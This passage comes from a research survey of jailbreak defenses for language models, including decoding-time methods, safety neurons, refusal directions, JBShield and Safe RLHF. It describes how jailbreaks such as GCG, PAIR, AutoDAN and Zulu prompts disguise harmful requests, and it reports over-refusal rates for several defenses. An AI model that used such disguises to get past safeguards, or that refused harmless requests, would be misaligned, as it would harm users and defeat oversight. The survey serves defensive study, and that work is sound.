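For written answers, ROSE sets α to 0.5, which means it subtracts half of a token's score under the reversed prompt from its score under the normal prompt. A token that scores 5 under the normal prompt and 8 under the reversed one ends up at 1. A token that scores 4 under the normal prompt and 1 under the reversed one ends up at 3.5, so it ranks higher. SafeDecoding moves the answer toward a safer model, while ROSE moves it away from a deliberately unsafe one. The unsafe model is easier to obtain because it takes only a prompt.

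Zhong and colleagues report that ROSE raised safety scores by up to 14 points, with no loss on two general tests. But they mostly asked plain harmful questions, and their one jailbreak experiment used a single well-known prompt. Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TERM*, later tested ROSE against seven kinds of jailbreak. Average attack success fell from 62 to 20 percent on Llama-3.1 8B but only from 59 to 55 percent on Qwen2.5 7B. Zhong and colleagues had found that ROSE helps most when the reversed prompt does the most damage, so perhaps Qwen2.5 didn't follow it. ROSE also raised average over-refusal on Llama-3.1 from 5.6 to 9.5 percent, and it is slow because it reads every query twice.

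RAIN drops the rule that a token, once written, has to stay. Li, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *RAIN*, let the model try out continuations, judge them and go back:

1. The model proposes several short continuations of the text so far.
2. The program chooses one to explore, namely the one with the highest v + c · p · √N / (1 + n). Here v is the continuation's average safety score so far, p its probability, n the number of times the program has tried it, and N the number of tries for all the candidates together. The constant c, set to 2, controls how strongly the program favors continuations it has neglected.
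3. The model answers a multiple-choice question about whether the resulting text is harmful, scoring +1 for harmless and −1 for harmful. It answers again with the options swapped, to cancel any preference for "A" or "B".
4. The program updates the score of that continuation and of others close to it in meaning, then rewinds and searches again.

After enough rounds, the program keeps the continuation it has visited most and moves on to the next stretch of text, without changing any weights.

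RAIN is best described as joint Chinese and Canadian work. Its first author was at Peking University and its corresponding author was at the University of Waterloo in Canada. Other co-authors were at Microsoft Research Asia and in Sydney.

RAIN depends on the model's ability to judge its own text, which is poor in small models. LLaMA 7B judged harmfulness correctly 52 percent of the time, barely better than guessing, while the 30B version managed 81 percent and Llama-2 70B 98 percent. RAIN also protects larger models better. It cut the success rate of GCG attacks from 86 to 72 percent on Vicuna 7B, from 83 to 38 percent on Vicuna 13B and from 94 to 19 percent on Vicuna 33B. On LLaMA 30B, it raised the share of harmless answers to sensitive questions from 82 to 97 percent. Having the model write 500 answers and pick the one it rated best achieved only 88 percent, so the guided search does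 help. But it makes generation about four times slower, a serious drawback for a service with many users. Li and colleagues say they tested only static attacks and make no claims about adaptive ones.

### Using the answer to find the request

A defense that acts only on the opening of an answer can't correct problems that appear later or that it failed to prevent at the start. Some evidence suggests that waiting helps a defense recognize harmful text. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the marker that normally begins an assistant's turn at later and later points in an answer. The further the answer had progressed, the more clearly the model's hidden states at that marker separated harmful from harmless text.

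SENTINEL, the Australian and Chinese defense by Chen and colleagues, also checks the answer as the model writes it. A jailbreak may hide its request in a thousand words of role play, but a useful answer has to address that request. If the hidden request is to explain how to cut down a stop sign, the answer will soon mention stop signs, and the words it shares with the prompt reveal the request.

To find the match, SENTINEL divides the prompt and the unfinished answer into overlapping windows of 5, 10 and 15 tokens and represents each window by its average hidden state. It then looks for weights **p** on the prompt's windows and **q** on the answer's windows that minimize

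**p**ᵀD_pa**q** − α(**p**ᵀD_pp**p** + **q**ᵀD_aa**q**)

The D matrices hold distances in meaning between windows: D_pa between prompt and answer, D_pp within the prompt, and D_aa within the answer. The first term is small when the heavily weighted windows in the prompt resemble those in the answer. The part in parentheses rewards variety, because otherwise all the weight could fall on one matching pair and the context would be lost. The researchers set α to 0.25.

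SENTINEL keeps the tokens with the highest weights, which removes most of the role play, and runs the shortened text through the model again. It scores the result along a refusal direction, along which the hidden states of refused and answered prompts differ. If the score is more than two standard deviations above the average for harmless text, SENTINEL stops the answer and adds a refusal. It repeats the check every ten tokens, up to ten times, so an answer that became harmful only after the first hundred tokens would presumably go undetected.

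| Model | GCG | PAIR | AutoDAN | Over-refusal on risky-sounding questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 81.67% → 6.00% | 67.33% → 7.33% | 84.67% → 2.67% | 5.34% → 20.76% |
| Mistral 7B | 90.00% → 4.00% | 67.00% → 2.00% | 90.33% → 0.67% | 1.73% → 24.66% |
| Llama-2 7B | 44.00% → 5.66% | 26.00% → 2.33% | 4.00% → 0.00% | 15.76% → 34.02% |
| Llama-3 8B | 44.67% → 0.67% | 18.33% → 1.66% | 3.67% → 0.67% | 7.44% → 29.70% |

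A trained classifier judged whether these attacks succeeded, so the low success rates are more believable than rates based on matching a list of phrases. Chen and colleagues also ran their own adaptive attack, which rarely succeeded. SENTINEL's over-refusal is substantial, though lower than that of most of the defenses they tested, and they call it low. On Llama-2, the suffix from Robust Prompt Optimization caused less over-refusal, at 23.45 percent. On everyday questions, SENTINEL's rate was about 3 percent or lower. The team estimates that the checks add less than 10 percent to the time for a long answer. The percentage should be higher for short harmless answers, which go through many of the same checks.

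### Changing the computation as the answer unfolds

TERM adjusts one layer of the model whenever the model's attention becomes unusually scattered. It does not compare two sets of predictions or look for the request. The work comes from a Chinese group at Nanjing University, with one co-author at Microsoft.

Attention is the mechanism by which a model decides how much each earlier token should count when it processes the current one. Entropy measures how widely it spreads that weight. After normalization, it is near 0 when a few tokens receive almost all the weight and near 1 when the weight is spread evenly. This is a kind of uncertainty about where to look, which is different from uncertainty about whether a request is harmful. Some harmless prompts also produce scattered attention, so Dang and colleagues measure the rise in entropy relative to the end of the user's own prompt. They convert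 the rise into a signal η between 0 and 1 and accumulate it over the answer:

C_t = ρ · C_{t−1} + (1 − ρ) · η_t

The factor ρ sets how long earlier signals continue to count. A brief jump therefore has little effect, while a lasting one builds up. The accumulated value C then determines how much of the layer's work reaches the rest of the model. Each layer adds an update R to the hidden state it receives, and TERM replaces R with ωR, where

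ω_t = 1 − β · C_t, limited to the range from −1 to 1

and β sets the strength of the intervention. When C is near zero, the layer works normally. As C rises, the update shrinks, and it can eventually change sign.

Dang and colleagues report the share of attacks that a model resisted. Converted to average attack success over the seven kinds of jailbreak, their main results are:

| Model | ASR, undefended | ASR with TERM | Over-refusal, undefended | Over-refusal with TERM |
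|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 61.9% | 3.0% | 5.6% | 1.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 58.6% | 1.6% | 5.0% | 0.6% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 69.7% | 10.7% | 13.7% | 6.8% |

TERM lowered over-refusal, which is unusual for a defense, and kept 94 percent of Llama-3.1's normal speed. Its results varied widely between models. In the Qwen3 family, attack success fell from 55 to 13 percent on the 1.7B model but only from 33 to 32 percent on the 8B. On Gemma-3 4B, over-refusal rose from 8.7 to 11.7 percent.

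It is less clear why the method works. Nothing in the formula favors refusal, and reversing a layer's update could just as easily have produced nonsense. But the reversal is essential, because without negative values of ω, attack success on Llama-3.1 was 58 percent, almost as high as with no defense. Removing either the comparison with the prompt or the accumulation over time made the model refuse about 80 percent of harmless requests. Dang and colleagues show that the intervention moved hidden states toward refusal on GCG prompts and away from it on harmless ones, but this doesn't explain why it had that effect.

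TERM requires no training, but someone has to choose the layer for each model. The researchers looked for layers where attention entropy best separated harmful requests from school mathematics problems. These are easy to tell apart because they differ in much more than harmfulness. The researchers leave adaptive and multi-turn attacks to future work.

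## Can safety be located inside a model and strengthened there?

TERM adjusts a single layer. Other groups go further in locating safety inside the model, arguing that much of a model's tendency to refuse depends on a few layers, a small share of the neurons, or even one direction among the hidden states. If they are right, a defender could strengthen that part without changing the rest of the model.

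### The refusal direction

Each hidden state marks a point in a space with several thousand dimensions, one for each number in it. Harmful requests that a model refuses and harmless ones that it answers tend to produce points in different regions of this space. The refusal direction is the arrow from the center of one region to the center of the other:

r = average hidden state of refused prompts − average hidden state of answered prompts

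Researchers usually take the hidden state of the prompt's last token, because by then the model has processed the whole prompt. Suppose a hidden state had only two numbers, and refused prompts averaged (4, 1) while answered ones averaged (1, 1). The difference between these averages, r, is (3, 0). Along that direction, a new prompt at (3.5, 2) is much closer to the refused average than to the answered one. A detector can use a prompt's position along r as a score, as SENTINEL does. A defense can also add a multiple of r to the hidden state to push the model toward refusing.

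Arditi and colleagues (2024), a team from the United States and Europe, made the strongest claim for this idea in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They found such a direction in 13 open models, and adding it made the models refuse even harmless requests. Finding the direction takes little compute because it requires only averages, but the averages don't show what the direction represents. If the harmful prompts are also shorter or blunter than the harmless ones, the direction will include that difference too.

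### Layers and neurons

*Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* (2025), a Chinese paper from USTC and Alibaba, tries to locate safety in whole layers. The researchers compared the vectors that malicious and ordinary questions produce at each layer to find where the model begins to distinguish them. To find the boundaries more precisely, they scaled the weights of candidate layers and observed how this changed the model's tendency to refuse harmless questions. They concluded that a small block of neighboring layers in the middle of the model is mainly responsible for distinguishing the two kinds of question.

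They used this result to protect models during fine-tuning, which can weaken safety training even when the new data is harmless. Their method keeps the safety layers fixed while training the others. It preserved much of the model's safety and took less computation than fine-tuning every layer. The method is designed to preserve existing safety, so even a model that keeps all of it can still be as easy to jailbreak as it was before fine-tuning.

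A group at Tsinghua University looked for smaller units. Besides attention, each layer of a language model contains a part called an MLP, which processes each token separately. The MLP has thousands of neurons, and each neuron's activation determines how strongly it adds its own fixed pattern to the hidden state. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, located the neurons most involved in safety as follows:

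1. They trained a model to follow instructions, then gave a copy of it safety training. This second stage only rescaled the neurons' activations, so each neuron kept the same role in both versions.
2. They had the first version answer a set of prompts, ran both versions over the same text, and gave each neuron a change score. The score is √(average of (a₁ − a₂)²), where a₁ and a₂ are the neuron's activations in the two versions and the average covers every token of the answers.
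3. They tested the neurons with the highest scores by copying activations. At each token, a program took the activations of those neurons from the safety-trained model, put them into the untrained one, and let that model choose the next token.

The team reports that copying about 20,000 neurons recovered over 90 percent of the effect of safety training. Those neurons make up 5.7 percent of the total in Llama-2 7B, 4.4 percent in Mistral 7B and 2.9 percent in Gemma 7B. Copying the same number of randomly chosen neurons had no effect. When the team repeated the training five times with different random seeds, the selected neurons overlapped by more than 95 percent.

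The 90 percent figure is a little generous. On ordinary harmful questions, copying brought Gemma's harm score from −8.2 to −12.6, while full safety training brought it to −13.6. (A trained model assigns these scores, and lower is safer.) This is 93 percent of the final score but only 81 percent of the improvement. On jailbreak prompts that users had shared online, the recovery was again smaller:

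| Model | Harm score before safety training | With copied activations | After safety training | Share of improvement recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 4.0 | −7.6 | −10.5 | 80% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.2 | −6.0 | −8.2 | 74% |
| Gemma 7B | −1.6 | −8.5 | −10.6 | 77% |

About a twentieth of the neurons are enough to recover three-quarters of the improvement, which is strong evidence that the main effects of safety training are in a small part of the model.

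The experiment isn't a practical defense, because anyone who can copy activations from a safety-trained model could use that model instead. The team also built a detector that reads 1,500 safety neurons at the end of a prompt and predicts whether the answer will be harmful. It averaged 79.4 percent accuracy on four sets of prompts it hadn't been trained on, so it would need to improve considerably before an operator could rely on it.

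About 15,000 of the safety neurons also mattered for helpfulness, but with different activations. When the researchers gave these neurons the activations they had in a model trained to be helpful, Llama-2 became more helpful and much less safe. Copying activations in the other direction made the helpful model safer and less helpful. This could explain part of the trade-off between jailbreak resistance and over-refusal, and it suggests that strengthening safety neurons can make a model less helpful.

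Zhao and colleagues (2025) use the term "safety neuron" differently in *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron*. The team, led from the National University of Singapore, looks for neurons that strongly affect the output for every query in a harmful set. It found that these make up less than 1 percent of a model's parameters and lie mostly in its first several layers. Its defense trains only those neurons. *SafeSeek* (2026) presents this approach and the Tsinghua one as two ways of finding safety neurons, but the Tsinghua method finds what safety training changed, while Zhao's finds what a model uses when it reads a harmful request.

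### Editing the layer that matters

Knowledge editing changes a small number of a model's weights to correct a specific output, such as an outdated fact, while affecting its other outputs as little as possible. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), a Chinese group led from Zhejiang University, applied it to safety in *Detoxifying Large Language Models via Knowledge Editing*. Their method, DINM, starts with a harmful prompt, a safe answer and an unsafe answer. It finds the layer where the hidden states for the two answers differ most, which the group calls the toxic region, and adjusts weights in that layer until the model is more likely to give the safe answer than the unsafe one.

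In Llama-2 7B, which has 32 layers, the toxic region was always near the end. It was layer 29 for 1,147 of 1,350 test cases, layer 30 for 182 and layer 32 for 21. After editing, the model gave a safe answer to the prompt used for the edit about 96 percent of the time, a fairly easy test because the method had just corrected the model on that prompt. The group checked for side effects by measuring ordinary question answering and summarization on a model edited with a single case. An operator would want to make many edits, and their side effects could add up.

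Layer-specific editing (LED) also retrains selected layers, but it directly targets jailbreaks. *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via Layer-specific Editing* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that finds layers critical for refusing, mostly early ones, and retrains them toward safe answers. JBShield's team lists LED as needing about 700 training prompts and no extra tokens when the model runs. LED comes from Singapore Management University, so it is neither Chinese nor Western work.

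### How American findings compare

Researchers in the United States also concluded that safety depends on a small part of the model. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), based mainly at Princeton, estimated in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* that about 3 percent of a model's weights are important for safety but not for general usefulness. Safety's reliance on the first few tokens of an answer, which Qi and colleagues measured, is a similar concentration. Li and Kim (2026), at North Carolina State University, argue in *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis* that safety training mainly teaches a model to choose between complying and refusing. Li wants models to keep reconsidering that choice throughout an answer.

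These American papers mostly treat concentration as a weakness, because a small safety mechanism is easier to damage or get around, while the Chinese papers more often treat it as an opportunity, because a small part is easier to monitor or strengthen. The division is far from strict. The Tsinghua study is mainly an analysis, and Circuit Breakers, an American method, trains models to disrupt the hidden states that lead to harmful answers. Both sets of papers also use the same tools and many of the same test models, so it would be hard to identify a paper's country from its methods alone.

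### How JBShield works

A successful jailbreak either keeps the model from detecting the harm, or the model detects it but something else outweighs it. Zhang and colleagues, the Wuhan-led team behind JBShield, argue for the second explanation. They also criticize earlier work on refusal directions for not explaining what the direction means, and replace that direction with two that have separate meanings.

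The "toxic concept" is what distinguishes harmful prompts from harmless ones. The "jailbreak concept" is what distinguishes jailbreaks from plain harmful prompts. The team extracts the toxic concept in three steps:

1. Pair N harmful prompts with N harmless ones at random.
2. Take the hidden state **e** of each prompt's last token and subtract within each pair, **d**ᵢ = **e**(harmfulᵢ) − **e**(harmlessᵢ). These differences are the rows of a matrix D.
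3. Apply singular value decomposition, a standard way of breaking a matrix into its main directions, and keep only the leading singular vector **v**. This is the vector of length 1 that makes the sum of (**d**ᵢ · **v**)² as large as possible.

The same steps produce the jailbreak concept when jailbreaks replace the harmful prompts and plain harmful prompts replace the harmless ones.

When all the pairs differ in much the same way, **v** points nearly along their average difference, and the toxic concept is close to an ordinary refusal direction. If two pairs differ by (3, 1) and (3, −1), for example, the average and **v** both point along the first coordinate. But if the differences are (1, 3) and (1, −3), the average still points along the first coordinate, while **v**, the leading singular vector, points along the second, where the individual differences are larger but cancel out in the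 average. Random pairing could therefore pick up differences in subject matter. The researchers acknowledge that ideal pairs would differ in only one respect, and rely on their results to show that random pairs are good enough.

To interpret the concepts, they looked up which words in the model's vocabulary each concept's vector matches best. In Mistral 7B, the toxic concept matched "caution" and "warning" for both harmful prompts and GCG jailbreaks. The jailbreak concept matched "sure" and "yes" for PAIR, "character" and "persona" for AutoDAN, and "translate" for requests written in Zulu. This supports the idea that the model detects the harm and the disguise separately. The match was less clear for Puzzler, which hides a request behind indirect clues. Its toxic concept matched only "implement" and fragments such as "pdata".

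JBShield next has to decide whether a new prompt x activates each concept. It uses one layer for the toxic concept and one for the jailbreak concept, choosing in each case the layer where the two kinds of prompt are least alike on average. It then calculates two scores:

s_toxic = cos(**e**(x) − average harmless state, **v**_toxic)

s_jailbreak = cos(**e**(x) − average harmful state, **v**_jailbreak)

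The cosine is 1 when two arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. JBShield flags the prompt only if both scores reach their thresholds. Each threshold is the value that gives the largest gap between the true positive rate and the false positive rate on the calibration data.

Requiring both concepts makes sense because each can appear without the other. A plain question about cutting down a stop sign should activate only the toxic concept, and the model can refuse it without help. Harmless role play should activate only the jailbreak concept, and the model should answer it.

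When JBShield flags a prompt, it changes the hidden states **h** at the two chosen layers:

new **h** at the toxic layer = **h** + δ_toxic · **v**_toxic

new **h** at the jailbreak layer = **h** − δ_jailbreak · **v**_jailbreak

Each δ is the average distance between the two kinds of calibration prompt along that direction. The defense therefore pushes a jailbreak further toward harmfulness by about the normal gap between harmless and harmful prompts, and removes about as much of the disguise as a typical jailbreak adds. The model then writes its own refusal, which, unlike a fixed message, can respond to the particular request.

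### What JBShield achieved in its original tests

The team calibrated JBShield separately for each attack on each model, using 30 jailbreaks, 30 harmful prompts and 30 harmless ones. Its average detection accuracy was 95 percent on test sets split evenly between jailbreaks and harmless prompts. More calibration examples didn't always help. On Mistral, accuracy against PAIR rose from 55 percent with 10 examples of each kind to 84 percent with 30. But accuracy against jailbreaks collected from social media fell from 90 percent with 10 to 81 percent with 50, which the researchers attribute to overfitting.

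With the correction also switched on, average attack success across the five models and nine attacks fell from 61 to 2 percent, though averaging the individual results gives 2.6 percent.

| Model | Average ASR, undefended | Average ASR with JBShield | Most successful remaining attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 77% | 10% | GCG, 36% |
| Vicuna 7B | 69% | 3% | GCG, 18% |
| Vicuna 13B | 64% | under 1% | DrAttack, 2% |
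| Llama-2 7B | 44% | under 1% | Social-media jailbreaks, 2% |
| Llama-3 8B | 49% | under 1% | Zulu, 2% |

The researchers scored seven of the attacks with the judge from SORRY-Bench, a test of refusal behavior, and checked the answers to Zulu and Base64 prompts by hand. This was better than searching the answers for refusal phrases. They ran five of the attacks afresh on the defended models and used static prompts for the other four.

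JBShield changed MMLU scores by less than 2 percent, as expected if it rarely flags exam questions. A more demanding test used 850 AutoDAN prompts in which the researchers replaced the harmful request with a harmless one. JBShield correctly let through 97 percent of these on Llama-2, 94 percent on Llama-3 and 91 percent on Vicuna 7B, but only 19 percent on Mistral and on Vicuna 13B. It therefore wrongly flagged about four in five of the harmless prompts on those last two models, though the team describes the decline in performance as slight. The toxic concept in those models may be responding to AutoDAN's role play as well as to harm. People who use chatbots for fiction would probably have harmless prompts flagged more often than one would expect from the MMLU scores.

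### Is an important part enough?

Finding a part that affects safety doesn't show that the part produces safety by itself. The Tsinghua experiment partly answers this objection, because adding the right activations from a safety-trained model to a model without safety training made the second model much safer. The answer is only partial because the safety-trained model's other neurons had helped to produce those activations at every token. Chen and colleagues at Tsinghua say they found which neurons matter but not how those neurons influence safety.

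Another reason for doubt is that, as *From Detection to Refusal* (2026) points out, an MLP neuron processes one token position at a time and can't compare tokens, so it can't identify which part of a prompt is harmful. It can only transform a safety signal that other parts of the model have already added to the hidden state. Strengthening the neurons would presumably do little against a jailbreak that prevented the signal from forming.

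JBShield needs a weaker assumption, that changing hidden states at the chosen layers reliably changes the answer while the rest of the model works normally. The fall in attack success supports this, but results with one correction removed are uneven. Average attack success was 12 percent without the toxic correction and 13 percent without the jailbreak correction, so both usually help. On Mistral, Puzzler never succeeded against the full defense but succeeded every time when the researchers removed either correction. GCG did better against the full defense on the same model, succeeding 36 percent of the time against both corrections and 20 percent against either one alone. Some of this may be chance, since the team used only about 50 prompts per attack. The two corrections may also sometimes interfere with each other, which would be surprising if the concepts were as separate as the theory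 suggests.

### Do the same parts matter elsewhere?

The studies differ on whether safety lies in the early, middle or last few layers. In *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue that the most informative layers vary between models and even between prompts on one model, so a defense that always watches the same layer will be less robust. Their Chinese group, led from Huazhong University of Science and Technology, proposes following a prompt through all the layers instead.

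Part of the disagreement comes from what each study measured. DINM compares safe and unsafe answers, so it unsurprisingly points to late layers, where the model is close to choosing its words. The USTC and Alibaba researchers compared questions, which a model interprets earlier. Neither result disproves the other, but "the safety layer" is a misleading general term.

In *GUARD-SLM*, a paper from Florida International University, Mia, Molto and colleagues (2026) plotted the hidden states of harmless prompts, plain harmful prompts and nine kinds of jailbreak for Llama-2 7B, Vicuna 7B and Mistral 7B. Jailbreaks were visible in every layer, so a detector might work reasonably well even without the ideal layer. However, the jailbreaks generally lay further from the harmless prompts than the plain harmful ones did. Since the jailbreaks contain the same kind of request with a disguise added, much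 of what the plots show is probably the disguise, and a new attack with a different disguise could look quite different.

The team from the National University of Singapore found that each language has its own safety neurons, with little overlap, so strengthening the English ones might do little for safety in Zulu. *Who Transfers Safety?* (2026), however, identifies a very small set of neurons that regulate safety across languages. A defender could target these to improve safety in languages with less training data.

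JBShield avoids some of these difficulties by choosing its layers again for every model, which requires only the 90 calibration prompts. Its developers tested whether its concepts carry over between attacks by calibrating it on one attack and testing it on another, using Mistral. Accuracy was above 84 percent in most cases, and above 90 percent for AutoDAN, Zulu and Base64 whichever attack had supplied the calibration examples. The exception was Puzzler, where accuracy was around 75 percent but the F1 score, which combines the share of jailbreaks caught with the share of flagged prompts that really are jailbreaks, fell below 0.2 out of 1. All these attacks existed when JBShield was designed. Its developers also tested attacks tailored to the defense, and other researchers re-tested it in 2026, but those results belong with the evidence on adaptive attackers.

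## How does safety training in China differ from adversarial training in the West?

Most of the defenses described so far change few or none of a model's weights, but developers can also train the whole model to be safer. The best-known Chinese work of this kind uses people's judgments about which answers are helpful and which are harmful. Western adversarial training uses attacks, often generated by a program during training. These methods address somewhat different problems. American companies also train on human judgments, and researchers in Beijing have also used adversarial optimization.

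### Collecting judgments of harm

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a common way to train a chatbot to give answers people prefer. Annotators compare answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the chatbot learns to write answers that the second model scores highly. Asking annotators only which answer is better works poorly when helpfulness and safety conflict, because a refusal may be the safest answer and also the least useful.

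In *BeaverTails*, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) at Peking University separated helpfulness from harmlessness. They hired more than 70 annotators, who first checked each question and answer together against 14 categories of harm and marked the pair safe only if it posed no risk in any category. The annotators then ranked several answers to the same question twice, once for each quality. Accurate instructions for making an illegal drug would rank high for helpfulness and very low for harmlessness.

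The dataset has 333,963 safety labels and 361,903 comparisons for each quality. The labels cover only 99,734 distinct question-answer pairs and 16,851 questions. Annotators agreed on whether a pair was safe 82 percent of the time, but they agreed on which of two answers was less harmful only 61 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent for random choices.

The data also came partly from American sources. Many of the questions came from a red-teaming dataset that Anthropic had published, and the answers came from Alpaca 7B, a Stanford model built on Meta's Llama.

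The same group later released a second dataset, described in *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024). It has 166,800 comparisons and safety labels for 265,000 question-answer pairs, based on 44,600 prompts. The labels cover 19 categories of harm and three levels of severity. Minor harm resolves without outside help, moderate harm calls for professionals or the government, and severe harm affects whole groups and takes national or international resources to repair. Language models wrote over three-quarters of the prompts. People and AI labeled the data together, which made the labels more consistent. Models trained on this dataset beat models trained on BeaverTails in 81 to 92 percent of comparisons, depending on the model and the quality compared.

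Both datasets classify requests by topic and by how much damage an answer could do, but not by how the request is disguised, which is what makes it a jailbreak.

### Helpfulness under a limit on harm

The Peking University group collected separate rankings so it could use them separately in training. In *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023), a reward model R scores an answer's helpfulness and a cost model C scores its harm. C is positive for harmful answers and negative for harmless ones.

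Ideally, the chatbot would earn as much reward as possible while never giving an answer with a cost above zero. Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee this for every answer, so the group put the limit on the average instead:

maximize J_R(θ) = average R, subject to J_C(θ) = average C + d ≤ 0

Here θ stands for the chatbot's weights, and d sets how strict the limit is. The group then turned this into a problem without a separate constraint:

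min over θ, max over λ ≥ 0: −J_R(θ) + λ · J_C(θ)

The number λ sets how heavily training weighs harm against helpfulness. Training raises λ when average cost is over the limit and lowers it when cost is well under, so that helpfulness counts for more. Suppose a change to the model would add 3 to its reward and 2 to its cost. The change is a net loss of 1 at λ = 2 but a net gain of 2 at λ = 0.5.

The group started from Alpaca 7B, which had little safety training, and trained it further in three rounds. Human annotators judged 53.08 percent of the original model's answers harmful, compared with 2.45 percent after the third round. They also rated the final model considerably more helpful. For comparison, the group tried seven fixed penalties for harm, and none balanced helpfulness and safety as well as the adjustable penalty.

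From the second round on, researchers attacked the model themselves and added to the training data the prompts that exposed weaknesses. The evaluation prompts came from the 14 harm categories, public datasets and this red-teaming. The figure of 2.45 percent is therefore weak evidence of how the model would handle an automated attack such as GCG. A limit on average cost also allows rare failures. If one training prompt in 10,000 is a jailbreak, the model can fail on it completely with almost no effect on the average.

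Later researchers have tried to enforce the limit more strictly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) notes that Safe RLHF offers no formal guarantee that the trained model meets it. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) proves that two new versions of the algorithm converge. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) requires every version of the model that runs during training to stay within the limits. All these guarantees depend on assumptions about the prompts and the feedback, and an attacker can choose prompts that violate those assumptions.

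### Correcting answers and unlearning them

The same Peking University group also found a way to use preference data without retraining the chatbot. Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Aligner*, trained a small separate model to rewrite the chatbot's answers. Each training example has a question x, an original answer y_o and a corrected answer y_c, and the small model learns to minimize

−log μ(y_c | y_o, x)

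where μ is the probability it gives to the correction. GPT-4, Llama-2 70B and human annotators wrote the corrections for about 50,000 examples. The group first trained the model to copy answers unchanged, so that it would learn to leave good ones mostly alone.

Because Aligner needs only the question and the answer, one trained copy can work with many chatbots, including those with private weights. The group tested it on 11 chatbots. With the 7B version, harmlessness improved by an average of 23.8 percent. For helpfulness, the average is 68.9 percent in the abstract but 21.9 percent in the results. The two figures appear to cover different datasets, since the higher one matches the average in the detailed scores for two dialogue datasets, which test empathy and reasoning, and the lower one matches the average for two safety datasets.

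Chatbots that were already cautious gained less. For Llama-2 70B, harmlessness rose by only 2.4 and 4.1 percent on the two safety datasets, and helpfulness fell by 6.6 percent on one of them. These percentages come from comparing corrected answers with the originals, so they don't measure reductions in attack success. Xu and colleagues have since tested Aligner against jailbreaks.

The group estimates that RLHF on a 70B chatbot takes 22.5 times the training resources of Aligner 7B. However, Aligner adds computation in use because it has to write a second answer after the chatbot has written the first. *Stream Aligner* (2025) instead corrects the answer one sentence at a time, so each correction can influence what follows.

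The Tsinghua group behind goal prioritization took a different approach. Jailbreaks for the same request can look completely different, but the harmful answers they produce are much alike. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *From Theft to Bomb-Making*, therefore trained models to make such answers improbable, a process known as unlearning. Their method, Safe Unlearning, minimizes the following loss on each harmful answer y_h:

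−log σ(−β · log(P_new(y_h | x) / P_old(y_h | x)))

P_old and P_new are the probabilities of the answer before and during training, β is a constant, and σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls as the answer becomes less likely than it was before training. Once the answer is very unlikely, the loss hardly changes, which keeps training from damaging the model by lowering the probability further. Two more terms teach the model to refuse harmful questions and keep answering harmless ones. The group describes the method as a light extension of an earlier method, Negative Preference Optimization, and considers its main contribution to be the finding that unlearning spreads.

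The training data contained 100 harmful questions, 1,000 ordinary conversations and no jailbreaks. After training, GCG's success rate against Llama-3.1 8B on 100 other harmful questions fell from 73 to 4 percent. The model also became far less likely to write harmful answers to questions outside its training data. Zhang and colleagues think this happened because harmful answers share steps, such as obtaining false papers, and openings, such as "Here's a plan".

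Unlearning worked less well when an answer could take many forms, as with a false article about a genocide, than when it could take only a few, as with instructions for building a pipe bomb. After unlearning, PAIR succeeded more often than the other attacks, largely with open-ended requests like the false article.

### Training against an attacker

Adversarial training assumes that someone is actively searching for the model's weaknesses. Its general objective is

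min over θ: average over (x, y) of [max over a: L(θ; a(x), y)]

Here x is a harmful request, y is the answer the model should give (usually a refusal), a is an attack that alters the request, and the loss L is high when the model is unlikely to give y. The inner step finds the attack that most increases the current model's loss, and the outer step changes the weights to reduce that loss. Safe RLHF also alternates between minimizing and maximizing, but its maximizing step only adjusts λ, the weight of the penalty on harm, and never produces a new prompt.

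Collecting attacks once and training on the stored set takes fewer resources. WildJailbreak, an American dataset, supports this kind of training. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) describes how the researchers gathered tactics from jailbreaks in real use, by hand and with GPT-4, and used them to build data for training and evaluation. The dataset therefore covers the disguises that the Peking University labels leave out. But a stored set doesn't change as the model learns, so a model can learn to refuse those prompts and still fail on a slightly different one.

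Regenerating attacks during training avoids this problem, but is expensive. GCG takes about 20 minutes to produce one attack on a 7B model with an A100, a powerful graphics processor (GPU). *HarmBench* (2024), which is mainly a benchmark for attacks and defenses, introduced R2D2 (Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense) as a way to reduce the cost. R2D2 keeps a pool of 180 attacks and goes on improving them:

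1. It picks eight attacks from the pool and runs five steps of GCG on each, using the current model.
2. It updates the weights to make the harmful target less likely and a fixed refusal more likely. Ordinary conversations in the same update help preserve the model's general ability.
3. Every 50 updates, it resets a fifth of the pool so that the attacks stay varied.

Running 500 updates on Mistral 7B took the researchers 16 hours on eight A100s, or 128 GPU-hours. Creating eight attacks from scratch for each update would alone have taken more than 1,300 GPU-hours.

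GCG succeeded 5.9 percent of the time on the resulting model and 31.8 percent on Llama-2 7B, until then one of the most resistant open models. The improvement was smaller against PAIR and TAP, which produce readable prompts, unlike GCG's strings. So even training on regenerated attacks protects best against attacks of the same kind. On MT-Bench, the trained model scored 6.0, compared with 6.5 for Mistral's own chat version.

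### The same idea in Beijing

Prompt Adversarial Tuning (PAT) is a Chinese defense that also regenerates attacks. *Fight Back Against Jailbreaking via Prompt Adversarial Tuning* (Mo, Wang and colleagues, 2024) explicitly bases the method on adversarial training. The researchers were all at Peking University except one, who was at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. PAT trains a 15-token prefix that the operator puts before the user's prompt, and it leaves the model's weights unchanged.

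A program first improves a 20-token attack, using the same kind of search as GCG. It then improves the prefix so as to minimize

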